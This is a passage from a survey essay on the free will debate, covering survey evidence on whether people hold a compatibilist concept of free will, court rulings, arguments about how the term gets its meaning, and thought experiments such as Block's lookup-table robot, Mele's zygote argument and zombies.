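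Latham tested the idea. He asked people which kind of universe ours is, and 81.6% said it is indeterministic. He then asked them about each combination in the table. If the idea is right, people who believe our world is indeterministic should say that we would still have free will if it turned out to be deterministic. People who believe our world is deterministic should say that, if it turned out to be indeterministic, people in other, deterministic worlds would lack free will. Both groups were unsure about these cases, which mattered most to the test.

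Latham counts this in favour of the conditional concept. He thinks people find it hard to set aside what they really believe about our world, so their real belief suggests one answer while the belief they are pretending to have suggests the other. People hesitated in just the two places where his theory says these beliefs should conflict, which gives him some support. But the theory predicted a yes and a no, and he got neither. People might also be unsure because these are the most confusing questions in the test, or because Murray is right that they have no settled concept to consult.

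The conditional concept also leaves much unexplained. It predicts that people will say the same thing about everyone in Universe A, but in the experiments by Nichols and Knobe they excused people in general and blamed Bill. It also doesn't explain why most students blamed Jill, whose universe doesn't seem to be ours. It does predict that people would become more compatibilist after reading an argument that our own universe is deterministic, as they did. But this is one of the results that Clark and colleagues attribute to the wish to blame, so it can't show which explanation is right. Latham also argues that people's judgements about who is free can't all be wrong, a claim that depends on how the words "free will" get their meaning.

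### What the criminal law asks

Criminal courts decide what happens to real people, whereas survey answers about hypothetical universes don't send anyone to prison. Defense lawyers also have every reason to try any excuse that might work. If Jones went on trial for poisoning his uncle, his lawyers could argue that he didn't know the bottle contained poison, that somebody had threatened to kill him, or that he was insane. They wouldn't succeed by arguing that the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature together entailed the murder.

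The tests that courts apply also look much like the conditions that compatibilists propose. The Model Penal Code, which American lawyers drew up in 1962 as a pattern for state laws, excuses a defendant if mental illness leaves him without substantial capacity to appreciate that his conduct is wrong or to make it conform to the law. This test is close to Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of reasons-responsiveness. A court could apply it to Smith and Jones without deciding whether determinism is true.

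But when American judges explain why the law may punish people, they sometimes sound like libertarians. In *United States v. Grayson* (1978), a prisoner who had escaped from a prison camp told the jury that he ran away because another inmate had threatened him. The trial judge decided that this was a lie and took it into account in sentencing him. In an earlier case, an appeals court had said that lying on the witness stand is weak evidence of whether a guilty person will reform, because the fear of prison would lead almost anyone to lie. The Supreme Court replied that this reasoning rested on "a deterministic view of human conduct" that was "inconsistent with the underlying precepts of our criminal justice system".

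The judgment goes on to call "belief in freedom of the human will" a foundation stone of the law (quoted in Brewer 2021, *Retributive Justice and Our Free Will Illusion*). It connects this freedom with the ability of "the normal individual to choose between good and evil". The Court took those words from a 1952 judgment about Morissette, a man who collected old bomb casings from an air force range and sold them for scrap, thinking nobody wanted them. In that case, the Court wrote about free will while defending an ordinary excuse of ignorance, and it overturned his conviction because the trial judge hadn't let the jury consider whether he meant to steal.

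Taken literally, the remark in *Grayson* is incompatibilist, and it is evidence that educated people who assign responsibility for a living think determinism would threaten it. But the Court was rejecting the idea that fear leaves a defendant with no real choice about whether to lie, not discussing determinism in the philosophers' sense. A compatibilist could reject that idea too, since plenty of frightened people tell the truth, and would also accept that normal people can choose between good and evil. American judges who mention free will usually mean only that the defendant could have done something else, and they seldom explain what that requires.

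The Court also didn't act as if the truth of determinism mattered. If punishment were fair only in an indeterministic world, one might expect judges to ask whether our world is indeterministic, or at least to explain why they are confident that it is. Courts have left that question to physicists, and states have continued to enforce their criminal codes while physicists disagree about quantum mechanics.

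### How much support compatibilists get

There is therefore good evidence, from courts and everyday life, that people blame and excuse one another without asking about determinism. There is also fair evidence that people in many countries still blame particular wrongdoers after reading that earlier events completely caused the wrongdoers' actions, although it's often unclear how much of that description the readers understood. Compatibilists can reasonably give these judgements extra weight, because moral practice consists of judging particular people, like Bill and Fred, rather than answering general questions about universes.

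But the general answers matter too, because people sometimes change how they treat one another when a principle persuades them, and most people who consider the matter in general terms say that nobody in a deterministic universe could be responsible. A practice can also depend on something that nobody involved has thought about. For thousands of years, bakers relied on living yeast to make bread rise without knowing that it was alive.

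So we can't conclude that ordinary people have a compatibilist notion of free will. Their ideas seem to conflict, or to be too vague to settle the question. The conditional concept would give compatibilists most of what they want, because people who had it would still consider themselves free whatever physicists discovered. But in the best direct test of it, people hesitated to give the answer compatibilists need.

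## Whether "free will" names whatever our moral practice picks out

Even if ordinary people have confused ideas about free will, they may still be talking about something real. People who believed that the sun went round the earth were still talking about the sun. Perhaps "free will" names whatever is present when people confidently say that someone acted freely, even if they are wrong about what it is like. If so, the existence of free will would follow almost directly from moral practice. Whether this argument works depends on reference-fixing, meaning whatever settles which thing a word names.

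### Learning "free" from examples

The British philosopher Antony Flew took this route in the 1950s. In one of his examples, which Gundogdu (2015) describes in *On Flew’s Compatibilism and His Objections to Theistic Libertarianism*, a young man called Murdo loves Mairi, asks her to marry him and does so, with no pressure from their families or anybody else. Flew thought nothing could be more natural than to say that Murdo married of his own free will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradigm Case Arguments* sets out the later form of his argument roughly as follows:

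1. Some people marry the person they want to marry, without threats, pressure or compulsion.
2. Marriages like these are paradigm cases, or standard examples, of free action.
3. So there are free actions.

The second premise rests on how people use and teach the phrase "of his own free will". If a foreigner asked what it meant, we might well describe a marriage like Murdo's. Denying that Murdo acted freely would then be like denying that a metal cylinder in Paris weighed a kilogram when it defined the kilogram. Flew readily accepted that Murdo's glands were among the causes of his proposal. He thought that learning about such causes tells us something about a free action without showing that it wasn't free.

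Flew's first version of the argument was stronger. He thought people could learn the phrase only from real examples ("how else could it be taught?"), so the fact that it had a meaning proved that there were free actions. Watkins (1957), in *Farewell to the Paradigm-Case Argument*, pointed out that the same reasoning would prove there had been miracles, since "miracle" has a meaning. People can also learn a word from a definition, as with "vacuum", or from stories about things that never happened. The later version avoids this mistake by stating separately that the examples exist. People disagree about whether anyone ever turned water into wine, but nobody doubts that couples like Murdo and Mairi get married.

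A sceptic must therefore deny that Murdo's marriage is a standard example of free action, and another of Watkins's objections supports this denial. The obvious examples of spies are people convicted of spying, but nobody can tell that someone is a spy just by looking, and those people might all be innocent. "Free" may be more like "spy" than like "red". Watkins concluded that Flew faced a dilemma. If "free" simply means "like Murdo's marriage", it is trivially true that Murdo married freely, and saying so won't reassure anyone worried about determinism. If "free" means something more, Murdo's marriage might not have been free.

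### Martians in control

Peter van Inwagen's reply to Flew in *An Essay on Free Will* is better known. Most philosophers think it refuted Flew, according to Jason Turner's *(Metasemantically) Securing Free Will* (2013). Van Inwagen imagines that Martians have always implanted a tiny device in every human being's brain at birth and used it to control the person's every thought and action, without anyone noticing. The Martians make Murdo propose to Mairi. His friends say that he married of his own free will, and parents use marriages like his to explain the phrase to their children.

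If the standard examples of free action must be free, then Murdo acted freely, and even finding the devices would give us no reason to doubt it. Van Inwagen thinks this is plainly wrong, and that anyone who found the devices should conclude that nobody had ever acted freely. He argues that if Flew's way of arguing leads to the wrong conclusion about the Martians, we can't trust it about determinism either. This doesn't assume that determinism is like Martian control.

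Flew could answer that his first premise is false in the Martian world, because the device compels Murdo to marry. But nobody in that world could discover this by watching weddings. He would have to admit that a hidden fact about the source of people's decisions can make even the standard examples unfree, and an incompatibilist will say that determinism is another such fact. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone who thinks that deterministic causes compel their effects could reject the first premise in our world too. Flew would then need to explain why determinism isn't a form of compulsion, which is what compatibilists and incompatibilists were already arguing about. Audi thinks van Inwagen's criticisms of this argument are mainly correct.

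### Robot cats and natural kinds

Some later philosophers treat free action as a natural kind, a category whose members share an underlying nature that people can discover. Gold is an example, since people named it long before chemists found out what distinguishes it from other shiny yellow minerals. This view offers a way out of Watkins's dilemma, because people could use examples to name free action and find out later what it is.

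Heller (1996), in *The mad scientist meets the robot cats*, uses an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose we discovered that all the creatures we call cats had always been robots under Martian control. Putnam thought we should conclude that cats are robots, not that there are no cats, because "cat" names whatever kind of thing these creatures are. Heller suggests that "free action" may work the same way. If it does, and determinism is true, then the past determined the actions that gave the phrase its meaning, so some determined actions are free.

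A compatibilist could then be right about the nature of free actions even if no compatibilist definition matched people's idea of them. Philosophers often test such definitions with stories about mad scientists who control people. On Heller's view, such a story may refute the definition without refuting compatibilism. Similarly, imagining another yellow metal can refute the definition of gold as "yellow metal", but it doesn't show what gold is made of.

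Russell Daw and Torin Alter objected in 2001 that Heller's reasoning has an awkward consequence in van Inwagen's story. If Martians controlled everybody, they would control all the standard examples of free action. So it seems that Martian-controlled actions would be free, just as cats would still be cats if they all turned out to be Martian-controlled robots. Turner suggests a reply for Heller. Someone who points at a cat could be naming cats, animals in general or fur, so she needs some idea of what she is naming. If the thing in front of her is too unlike that idea, she fails to name anything. Perhaps people under Martian control are too unlike our idea of people acting freely. But then it's unclear why robots aren't too unlike our idea of cats.

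Deery (2021) relies on a looser notion of a natural kind. Orangutans may have no single feature that makes them orangutans, but they share features that tend to occur together because of common descent. Deery thinks free actions belong together in a similar way. In his view, people act freely most of the time, provided they use a cluster of capacities that are connected in the right ways to each other and to the world. He concludes that free will exists. He doesn't argue directly that it is compatible with determinism, but he thinks his view favours compatibilism over libertarianism.

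In *Free Choices Are a Natural Kind*, Deery says that this view overcomes the Martian objection. The view does give him grounds to deny that Murdo is free. If the device dictates each of Murdo's thoughts separately, his decision to propose doesn't depend on his love for Mairi in the way such decisions normally do, even though the two always match. It is harder to deny that Murdo is free if the Martians only adjust his wishes and then leave him to deliberate, much as the neuroscientists did with Professor Plum. Philosophers disagree about whether people can act freely after that kind of manipulation.

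### An imaginary interpreter

Turner thinks we can defend an argument like Flew's without treating free action as a natural kind. He starts from the idea that a word gets its meaning from how people use it. An interpreter might know everything about what people say and do, and what they would say and do in other circumstances, without yet knowing what their words mean. She would have to choose meanings that make them as truthful, rational and understandable as possible. People confidently call many actions free, so she would have a strong reason to choose a meaning on which some of those actions are free, even if she found that determinism is true.

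She will also hear some people say that nobody could be free in a deterministic world and others say the opposite, and she can't make both groups right. Turner thinks she should give more weight to the everyday judgements, because there are far more of them and because people's behaviour would be hard to understand if they were all false. He claims only that discovering determinism would give us no reason to stop believing in free will, much as the conditional concept implies. He doesn't conclude that compatibilism is true, because if our world is indeterministic, the interpreter might choose a meaning that applies only to undetermined actions.

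Turner answers van Inwagen by comparing "free" with "solid". Most people assume that a solid object has no empty space inside it. Physicists are often said to have shown that tables are mostly empty space, yet we still call them solid. We can also imagine a world where every object is a thin shell around a vacuum, and a demon instantly covers any cut with a new surface. People in that world would call tables solid too, but if they found out about the demon, they should conclude that nothing had ever been solid.

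The difference is one of degree. In real tables, forces hold the particles rigidly together, so the empty space behaves much as people expected filled space to. The demon's tables would violate nearly everything people believe about solid things. Turner thinks Martian control would similarly violate what people believe about freedom, while determinism would violate much less of it. People formed their idea of freedom by dealing with one another, which gave them good reason to watch for threats and manipulation but none to think about the state of every particle. The interpreter would therefore refuse to call Murdo free if Martians controlled him, but might call him free if determinism were true.

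This is a good reply to van Inwagen because it agrees with his answer about the Martians and still keeps the argument about determinism. It also helps against Pereboom's claim that manipulation and ordinary determinism don't differ in any important way. Even if people's idea of freedom included that claim, the interpreter could drop it, just as she dropped the belief that solid things contain no empty space. But she is choosing what words mean. She may have a good reason to apply "free" to Jones and not to Plum without being able to explain why Jones deserves blame and Plum doesn't.

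Turner admits that the argument also depends on what people would say if they learned that determinism was true. People once called whales fish, but took it back when they learned more biology, so an interpreter shouldn't choose a meaning of "fish" that includes whales. If people who learned that determinism was true would stop calling any action free, the interpreter shouldn't choose a meaning of "free" that includes those actions. Turner thinks they wouldn't stop, and cites the surveys about Jeremy the bank robber and Jill the necklace thief, which he helped to conduct. But many people who call such wrongdoers free may not have fully accepted that the future is fixed, so this evidence is weaker than it seemed in 2013.

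### Could everyone be wrong about free will?

Latham goes further and argues that people cannot be systematically wrong about who is free. He thinks "free will" means roughly whatever most of our judgements that someone acted freely track. People can be wrong in particular cases, but as long as there is some real difference between the actions they call free and the ones they call unfree, most of their judgements must be right. He compares this with discovering that we live in a computer simulation. Some philosophers think we would then have learned that trees are parts of a simulation, not that there are no trees.

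One objection is that free and unfree actions might turn out to have the same underlying nature. Latham answers it by comparing them with water and ice. Both are H2O, and chemists find it useful to put them in one category, but someone who orders water in a restaurant doesn't want a glass of ice. We can therefore sort things into metaphysical kinds, by their underlying nature, or into social kinds, by differences that matter in everyday life. If determinism is true, treading on a friend's foot deliberately and treading on it because somebody pushed you may belong to the same metaphysical kind, but they still belong to different social kinds, because your friend will care which you did.

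Latham offers a weak and a strong version of his claim. In the weak version, the metaphysical and social ways of sorting actions both matter, and people might lack free will in the metaphysical sense while having it in the social sense. In the strong version, only the social sense matters. Chemists have a use for a category that includes both water and ice, but Latham doubts that anyone has a comparable use for sorting actions by whether they are determined.

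Sceptics have a use for it, or for something like it. They want to know whether anyone deserves to suffer, and a deep fact that is true of all actions might show that nobody does. Anyone who cares about that question can't treat the deep facts as irrelevant before finding out whether they affect what people deserve.

Latham assumes that our practices of sorting actions are not defective, and that we cannot and should not revise them. He says arguing for this is "a job for another paper". But sceptics think part of the practice is defective. Without the assumption, Latham's argument shows that people are responding to real differences between actions, which Pereboom accepts. It does not show that those differences make anyone deserve blame.

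He also uses "free will" to mean more than the control that responsibility requires. One of his examples is an advertisement that influences what people buy through processes they aren't aware of. He says people dislike this because it seems to interfere with their freedom, not because it makes them less responsible. If he is right about such cases, people could have free will in his sense without deserving blame for anything.

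### Witches and whales

When people discover that they were seriously mistaken about the thing a word names, they sometimes keep the word and sometimes conclude that there was no such thing. Biologists kept the word "whale" after finding that whales weren't fish, and physicists kept "atom", which comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", after splitting one. But when people stopped believing that anyone had made a pact with the Devil, they concluded that there were no witches, even though the accused women were real.

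Shaun Nichols thinks that "free will" can refer according to either of two conventions. On one, a word names whatever fits the description that people associate with it, and nothing if nothing fits. On the other, which philosophers call causal-historical, it names whatever people originally applied it to, even if they badly misunderstood it. Nichols and two colleagues found experimental evidence that people switch between these conventions, depending on the sentence. Galen Strawson can therefore be right that free will doesn't exist, and Manuel Vargas can be right that it exists but isn't what we thought. Nichols adds that people may choose a convention to suit their practical interests.

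All this assumes that the ordinary idea of free will contains a serious mistake. Nichols thinks people falsely believe that their choices are undetermined. A libertarian would deny that the belief is false, and many compatibilists would deny that it is part of the ordinary idea. Caruso (2015), in *Free will eliminativism*, grants the assumption for the sake of argument, but thinks "free will" then names nothing on either convention.

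On the descriptive convention, "free will" refers to nothing, because nothing fits the description. On the causal-historical convention, what it refers to depends on what people originally applied the words to. Nobody could point at free will as they could at a whale, so Caruso suggests that they were trying to name a feeling, the sense of freely choosing what to do. He asks us to imagine people who respond to reasons as we do but never have this feeling. They act the way people using a Ouija board do when they push the pointer without feeling that they are doing it. He thinks such people would never have thought of free will. If the feeling presents our choices as undetermined in the way libertarians believe, and our choices aren't like that, then the original attempt to name free will failed.

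But people can use a feeling to name something without understanding what causes it. They first identified heat by how it feels. They couldn't tell from the feeling that heat involves moving molecules, but "heat" still named something real. Perhaps ordinary deliberation, which certainly exists, causes the sense of choosing freely. McCormick (2022) makes a related objection in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, that the original naming fails only if whatever people were naming had to match the libertarian part of the feeling. Requiring that match would mean identifying free will by a description again. McCormick adds that even if the original naming failed, people could later have used the same word to name something that exists.

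Caruso also doubts that the practices of praise and blame could have given "free will" its meaning, because they vary too much. In some honour cultures, a murderer's relatives may be killed in his place, though they had no control over the murder. This variation is a problem for anyone who thinks one universal practice settles what "free will" means. But a society can punish relatives and still distinguish murder from an accident, just as a court can make a company pay for an employee's carelessness without thinking its shareholders were careless.

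### What is at stake in keeping the word

If both conventions are available, McCormick thinks we should choose the one that serves our most important moral concerns. She imagines a village healer, Anne, whose neighbours accuse her of witchcraft. A scholar who uses "witch" for people with Anne's knowledge of herbs might truthfully say that Anne is a witch. But saying so could get her killed, and saving innocent people matters more than learning about herbs. So he should use "witch" only for people who have made a pact with the Devil, and say that there are no witches.

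McCormick thinks moral concerns favour keeping the term "free will". In one example, an autocrat named Vlad is on trial for ordering attacks on hospitals and schools. Yulia, whose only child died in an airstrike, testifies that he acted freely and is to blame. Vlad's lawyers reply that he didn't choose his genes or his brutal upbringing, so he isn't free in the sense that deserved punishment requires. Nichols would accept that both sides are right, but a court can't find Vlad both guilty and not guilty. McCormick would side with Yulia, because protecting and defending victims matters more than avoiding harm that wrongdoers may not deserve. She thinks wrongs like Vlad's imply that the victims don't matter, and that failing to hold him responsible can confirm this.

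Her argument is about what we should do, and it is meant to hold even if the lawyers are right about desert, so it doesn't show that Vlad has the free will that sceptics deny. A court could also accept both Yulia's statement and the lawyers' once it was clear what each meant. Yulia may mean that Vlad knew what he was doing and chose to do it, and the lawyers may mean that he doesn't deserve to suffer for it. The judges would still have to decide what to do with him. A sceptic could support condemning him publicly and locking him up to protect others, but couldn't honestly tell Yulia that he deserved to suffer. McCormick is right that sceptics seldom discuss how to explain this to victims.

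Whether to keep the word therefore depends on how much basic desert matters to the idea of free will. People could stop believing that whales were fish and keep the word "whale", because being a fish mattered little to what they wanted to say about whales. But the supposed pact with the Devil was people's reason for burning witches, and without it they had no use for the accusation. People use the idea of free will for many things that don't require desert, such as deciding whose promises to trust or whether to accept an apology. But they also use it to justify making people suffer in return for what they did. If nobody deserved that, we could still say that Jones poisoned his uncle of his own free will, but we couldn't give that as a reason to make him suffer.

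## Whether a world without free will could contain the same behaviour

Whatever settles the meaning of "free will", we can ask whether people in a world without it could behave exactly as we do. The answer depends on what free will is and on how closely that world has to match ours. "Behaviour" here means bodily movements and speech. If it meant acting for reasons, many compatibilists would say that people who behave as we do obviously have free will.

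### Five grades of match

A copy of Jones could match him to different degrees. One copy might say and do everything that Jones does, including poisoning his uncle, but would still have poisoned him if the uncle had changed his will, whereas Jones would not. A closer copy would also match what Jones would do in all other circumstances. An even closer copy would also have the same internal organisation, with states that play the same roles as Jones's beliefs, desires and reasoning, though perhaps in silicon instead of brain cells.

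We can also compare whole worlds. Two worlds have the same complete physical history if every particle does the same thing at every moment in both. Their laws of nature might still differ, because something that happens by chance in one could be inevitable in the other. The closest match has both the same history and the same laws.

The table shows whether a copy of a world with free will could lack it, according to five views. Some compatibilists, such as Wallace, require only that people have the right capacities when they act. Others, such as Fischer and Ravizza, add a condition on people's past. Event-causal libertarians think a choice is free when the person's own reasons cause it without making it inevitable, and agent-causal libertarians think the person must also cause it. Galen Strawson's Basic Argument implies that no world contains free will, so the original would have no free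 will for a copy to lack.

| How close the match is | Reasons-responsiveness alone | Reasons-responsiveness and the right past | Event-causal libertarianism | Agent causation | Galen Strawson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same actual movements and speech | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No world has it |
| Same behaviour in all other circumstances too | Yes, if it matters what produces the behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No world has it |
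| Same internal organisation | No | Yes | Yes, if the copy can be deterministic | Yes | No world has it |
| Same complete physical history | Only if laws can differ when events don't | Only if laws can differ when events don't | Only if laws can differ when events don't | Yes, if agent causation isn't physical | No world has it |
| Same history and same laws | No | No | No | Yes, unless the laws guarantee agent causation | No world has it |

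The compatibilist answers assume that free will doesn't require consciousness, which some philosophers dispute. The answers about actual movements and speech are the least controversial. If hidden Martians moved everyone's body according to a script, people would behave as they do here, but not because of their reasons.

### Behaviour without reasoning

It is harder to imagine people who don't reason at all but who would also behave like us in every other situation. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that does this for typed conversation. Programmers list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the reply. When the person types another sentence,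 the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three, and so on. It has a sensible reply to anything anyone might say, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

Block then extends the idea from conversation to all behaviour. He argues that a being could be just as intelligent if its senses could send it only a limited number of different signals in a given time, much as a newspaper picture contains a limited number of dots. Programmers could therefore list a response to every possible series of sights and sounds. A robot with the right list would poison the uncle when Jones does, and would put the poison away if the uncle changed his will.

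The robot's behaviour varies with the reasons for and against the murder, in a pattern that makes sense to other people. A compatibilist who defined reasons-responsiveness by that pattern alone would have to say that the robot controls its actions as well as Jones does. But Fischer and Ravizza also require the process behind an action to recognise reasons, and the robot only matches signals against a list. Only the programmers, if anyone, recognised that an inheritance might tempt someone to kill. So compatibilists have good grounds for denying that the robot has free will, though no test of its behaviour would reveal the difference. An event-causal libertarian can also deny that the robot has free will, because it has no reasons of its own to cause its choices, even though their randomness leaves its future open.

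If programmers wrote the lists, a world full of these robots contains, or once contained, people with free will. In a world with no free will at all, the lists would have to arise without programmers. Block thinks this is logically possible, though it would be an extraordinary accident.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimates that an hour's conversation would require about 10<sup>1500</sup> strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends the Turing Test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their conversation, by arguing that no machine could pass it by memorising answers. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The same reply works for free will. The robot's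 size would matter if somebody suggested that our neighbours might be such robots, but it doesn't make the description of the robot incoherent.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* makes a different objection, that the machine's use of language, not its internal workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the machine doesn't match a person's behaviour. But this is hard to believe of the robot, since the programmers can list whatever Jones would say in response to anything he might see or hear.

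Another of Block's examples is less convincing when applied to free will. A computer calculates the motion of every particle in your body and moves a robot accordingly. Block thinks the robot would behave as you do when you do philosophy, but would not be doing philosophy. Yet if the computer did this for Jones, its calculation would include something corresponding to every step of his reasoning. Block also mentions computers that simulate a person's neurons or psychology. One that simulated Jones's psychology would weigh something like his greed against something like his affection for his uncle. It would have the same internal organisation as Jones, and if reasons-responsiveness is all that free will requires, it would have as much free will as he does.

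### The same capacities with a different past

Suppose a world came into existence this morning, with old photographs and people who seem to remember growing up. At noon, Jones poisons his uncle there just as he does here. His capacities are the same as in our world, so on Wallace's theory he is just as responsible. But on Fischer and Ravizza's theory, people are responsible only if they have taken responsibility for the way they make decisions, after learning from experience that others may fairly blame them. In the new world, Jones believes that others may fairly blame him, but he has had no time to learn it from experience. So on their theory, this could be a world without free will in which everyone behaves normally, at least for its first few hours.

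Alfred Mele has proposed a weaker condition on the past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it rules out only certain ways of acquiring values. Two of his characters, Ann and Beth, have the same psychology when they act, but Ann acts freely and Beth doesn't, because Beth acquired her values through a process that bypassed her ability to assess them. The new Jones might pass this test, because he had no abilities to bypass when he came into existence. On Mele's condition, a world without free will would have to be full of people who acquired their values as Beth did.

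Changing somebody's past doesn't always make this difference. In Mele's example, the goddess Diana designs a fertilised egg, or zygote, in a deterministic universe so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will do what she wants thirty years later. Ernie is mentally healthy, well informed and unusually self-controlled. Nobody ever coerces him, and he thinks carefully before he does what Diana wanted. Mele then imagines another deterministic universe in which an identical zygote forms in the ordinary way. The man it becomes, whom the encyclopedia calls Bernie, does what Ernie does, "down to the smallest detail".

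The zygote argument for incompatibilism, which Mele presents without endorsing, runs as follows:

1. Because of the way Diana made his zygote, Ernie has no free will and isn't responsible for anything.
2. The difference between Ernie's origin and the origin of an ordinary person in a deterministic universe doesn't affect free will or responsibility.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe has free will.

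Few theories support the idea that Ernie is a copy of Bernie without Bernie's free will. Ernie grew up, learned to take responsibility and assessed his own values as Bernie did, so he meets both kinds of condition on the past. Mele therefore thinks compatibilists should reject the first premise and say that Ernie is free. Fischer does so in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, where he replaces the goddess with an ordinary couple, John and Mary. Fischer thinks their plans don't affect whether the adult Ernie is responsible for what he does, even if they conceived him so that he would do it thirty years later.

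Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, asks what is supposed to make Ernie unfree. If it is determinism alone, the first premise assumes what the argument is meant to prove. If it is determinism combined with Diana's planning, then Bernie, whom nobody planned, differs from Ernie in a way that matters, and the second premise is false. To test the remaining possibility, that Diana's planning is enough by itself, Kearns imagines an indeterministic universe where Diana has made Ernie so that he might be incapacitated at any moment but will otherwise do as she planned. Kearns is not sure that this Ernie is unfree. Even if he is, we can't infer that determinism without planning would also make people unfree.

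An incompatibilist could answer that we can know Ernie is unfree before we know why, as a doctor can know that a patient is ill before making a diagnosis. But this answer works only if people who don't already believe that determinism rules out free will have a strong intuition that Ernie is unfree.

### A copy without an open future

An event-causal libertarian may think that Alice, who was torn between lying and telling the truth, chose freely. We can imagine a deterministic copy of her. Hadley's *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon* describes a clockwork figure that decides whether to drink a cup of tea. We could record the output of a quantum random number generator, encode it on gear wheels and use the wheels to determine the figure's decisions. An outside observer could not tell these decisions from random ones, even though the wheels fixed them in advance.

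If Alice's copy had a similar record hidden in her brain, she would hesitate, think about the same reasons and tell the truth, but she could not have lied with everything up to that moment exactly the same. The libertarian will say the copy lacks Alice's free will. He might also deny that she has the same internal organisation, since Alice's reasons left her choice open, while a hidden record settled the copy's choice. But if the same organisation has to include the same chances, a copy who has it makes a choice as open as Alice's, and her reasons cause it in the same way, so she has free will too.

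### The same events under different laws

Alice's copy differs from her physically, because there is a record in her brain. To remove that difference, suppose every particle does the same thing in two worlds, but the laws of the first give Alice an even chance of lying, while the laws of the second guarantee that she tells the truth. An event-causal libertarian would say that she acts freely only in the first.

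We can also change the laws of nature in a way that matters to compatibilists. Suppose the laws only list where each particle will be at each moment, whatever the other particles are doing. Jones thinks about the inheritance and then poisons his uncle, as he does in our world. But his hand would have moved the same way if his uncle had changed his will, so he isn't responding to reasons. Experience didn't teach him to take responsibility as a child either, since he would have formed the same beliefs whatever happened to him. This world matches ours in everything Jones actually does, but not in what he would do in other circumstances.

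Whether these pairs of worlds are possible depends on what laws are. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that a law is a real connection between properties, so that anything with one property must have another. Such a connection might exist in one world and be absent from another where the same events happen by coincidence. Humeans, named after David Hume, think there are no such connections and that laws merely summarise events.

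Beebee and Mele, in *Humean Compatibilism*, illustrate the Humean view with a story set after the end of the world. Sam has recorded everything that ever happened, and Pat searches his record for patterns. On David Lewis's version of the view, the laws are the generalisations that best combine simplicity with information about what happens. A list of every particle's position wouldn't qualify, because it is too complicated. If Sam had written the same record in another world, Pat would have found the same laws. Loewer (1996), in *Humean Supervenience*, discusses a statement by Lewis that includes the line "There is no difference without difference in the arrangement of qualities." As Earman and Roberts (2005) point out, it follows trivially from the Humean view that the laws can't differ unless the events do. Similarly, two classes with the same marks can't have different averages.

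Critics of the Humean view of laws often appeal to intuitions about remote possible worlds, as Beebee (2000) notes. One such world contains only a single particle, moving at a constant speed forever. It seems that this world could either have a law of gravity or lack one, even though gravity would never affect anything there. A Humean can answer that this intuition assumes that laws govern events from outside, which Humeans deny. So an incompatibilist who relies on a world with the same events but different laws must first defend a view of laws that many philosophers reject.

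The Humean view also gives compatibilists a reply to the consequence argument, which assumes that nobody has any power over the laws. Suppose determinism is true and Fred will have toast tomorrow. Beebee and Mele point out that, on the Humean view, the laws partly describe what happens tomorrow, and nothing that has happened so far guarantees that he will have toast. If Fred skipped breakfast, the laws would be different. In this sense the laws are up to him, although the past and the actual laws together entail that he will have toast.

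Loew and Hüttemann (2022), in *Are we free to make the laws?*, think this argument is incomplete, because facts about the future can limit what people are able to do. Suppose Fred is in a taxi to the airport, and the only flight that would get him to a conference in time is going to be cancelled. Even if nothing yet guarantees the cancellation, Fred can't get to the conference, because the cancellation isn't up to him. Beebee and Mele need to show that the laws are more like Fred's breakfast, which is up to him, than like the cancellation. Loew and Hüttemann think a Humean can show this, because people's actions are among the events that make the laws what they are. Hetherington, in *So Far Incompatibilism and the Consequence Argument*, thinks an incompatibilist can avoid the problem by revising the argument.

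The Humean view raises another problem for incompatibilists. If laws summarise the whole of history, two worlds could be identical until a million years after Fred's death and then diverge, so that only one of them is deterministic. An incompatibilist who is also a Humean would have to say that Fred's freedom depends on events long after his death. Beebee and Mele find it "rather peculiar" to wait until the end of the world before deciding whether Fred could have skipped breakfast. Loew and Hüttemann reply that a Humean should already accept this kind of dependence, since on her view even whether a vase is breakable depends partly on the distant future.

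Beebee and Mele admit that their view has a problem about luck strikingly similar to the one libertarians face. If everything up to this moment leaves open whether Fred will have toast, we can ask what makes the outcome up to him, as van Inwagen asked about Alice.

### The same events and the same laws

If two worlds share their entire history and their laws, they also share what Jones would have done in other circumstances, how he acquired his values, and what chance Alice had of lying. If events and laws settle what causes what, as is usually assumed, compatibilists and event-causal libertarians must then say that both worlds have free will or neither does.

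Agent causation may be different. Suppose two worlds have the same laws, which give Alice an even chance of lying, and she tells the truth in both. In one world she causes that choice herself, and in the other it just happens. If agent causation is something over and above physical events, nothing here rules out this difference. An agent-causal libertarian could still reject that possibility by saying that the laws give anyone with a brain like Alice's the power to cause their own choices, so she would have that power in both worlds.

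This resembles a dispute about zombies, which in philosophy are exact physical copies of people but have no conscious experiences. David Chalmers uses them to argue that consciousness isn't physical. As Khawaja explains in *Interactionist Zombies*, critics reply that if a zombie winces and screams exactly as we do, then pain makes no difference to our wincing and screaming. Chalmers answers that consciousness is one of the causes of our behaviour, and that a zombie's behaviour has gaps where those causes would be. Khawaja objects that if the physical laws are deterministic and nothing outside physics interferes, physical causes are enough to produce the behaviour, so there are no gaps.

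That objection is weaker against a copy without agent causation, because physical laws that leave Alice's choice open also leave room for her to determine it. But the critics' original complaint still applies, because her copy tells the truth without agent causation. A libertarian therefore has to explain what difference it makes that Alice causes the choice, rather than the choice simply happening.

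### Could a zombie be to blame?

If free will requires consciousness, a world of zombies would be another world without free will where everybody behaves as we do. Neil Levy thinks that responsibility doesn't require "phenomenal" consciousness, meaning the felt quality of experiences such as pain. His zombies need only have the same internal organisation as us, and may differ from us physically. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, sets out his argument in five steps:

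1. Zombies don't have phenomenal consciousness.
2. Anything that people can do, zombies can do too.
3. Some of the things people can do, such as thinking about reasons and controlling themselves, are enough to make them morally responsible.
4. So zombies can also do enough to be morally responsible.
5. So moral responsibility doesn't require phenomenal consciousness.

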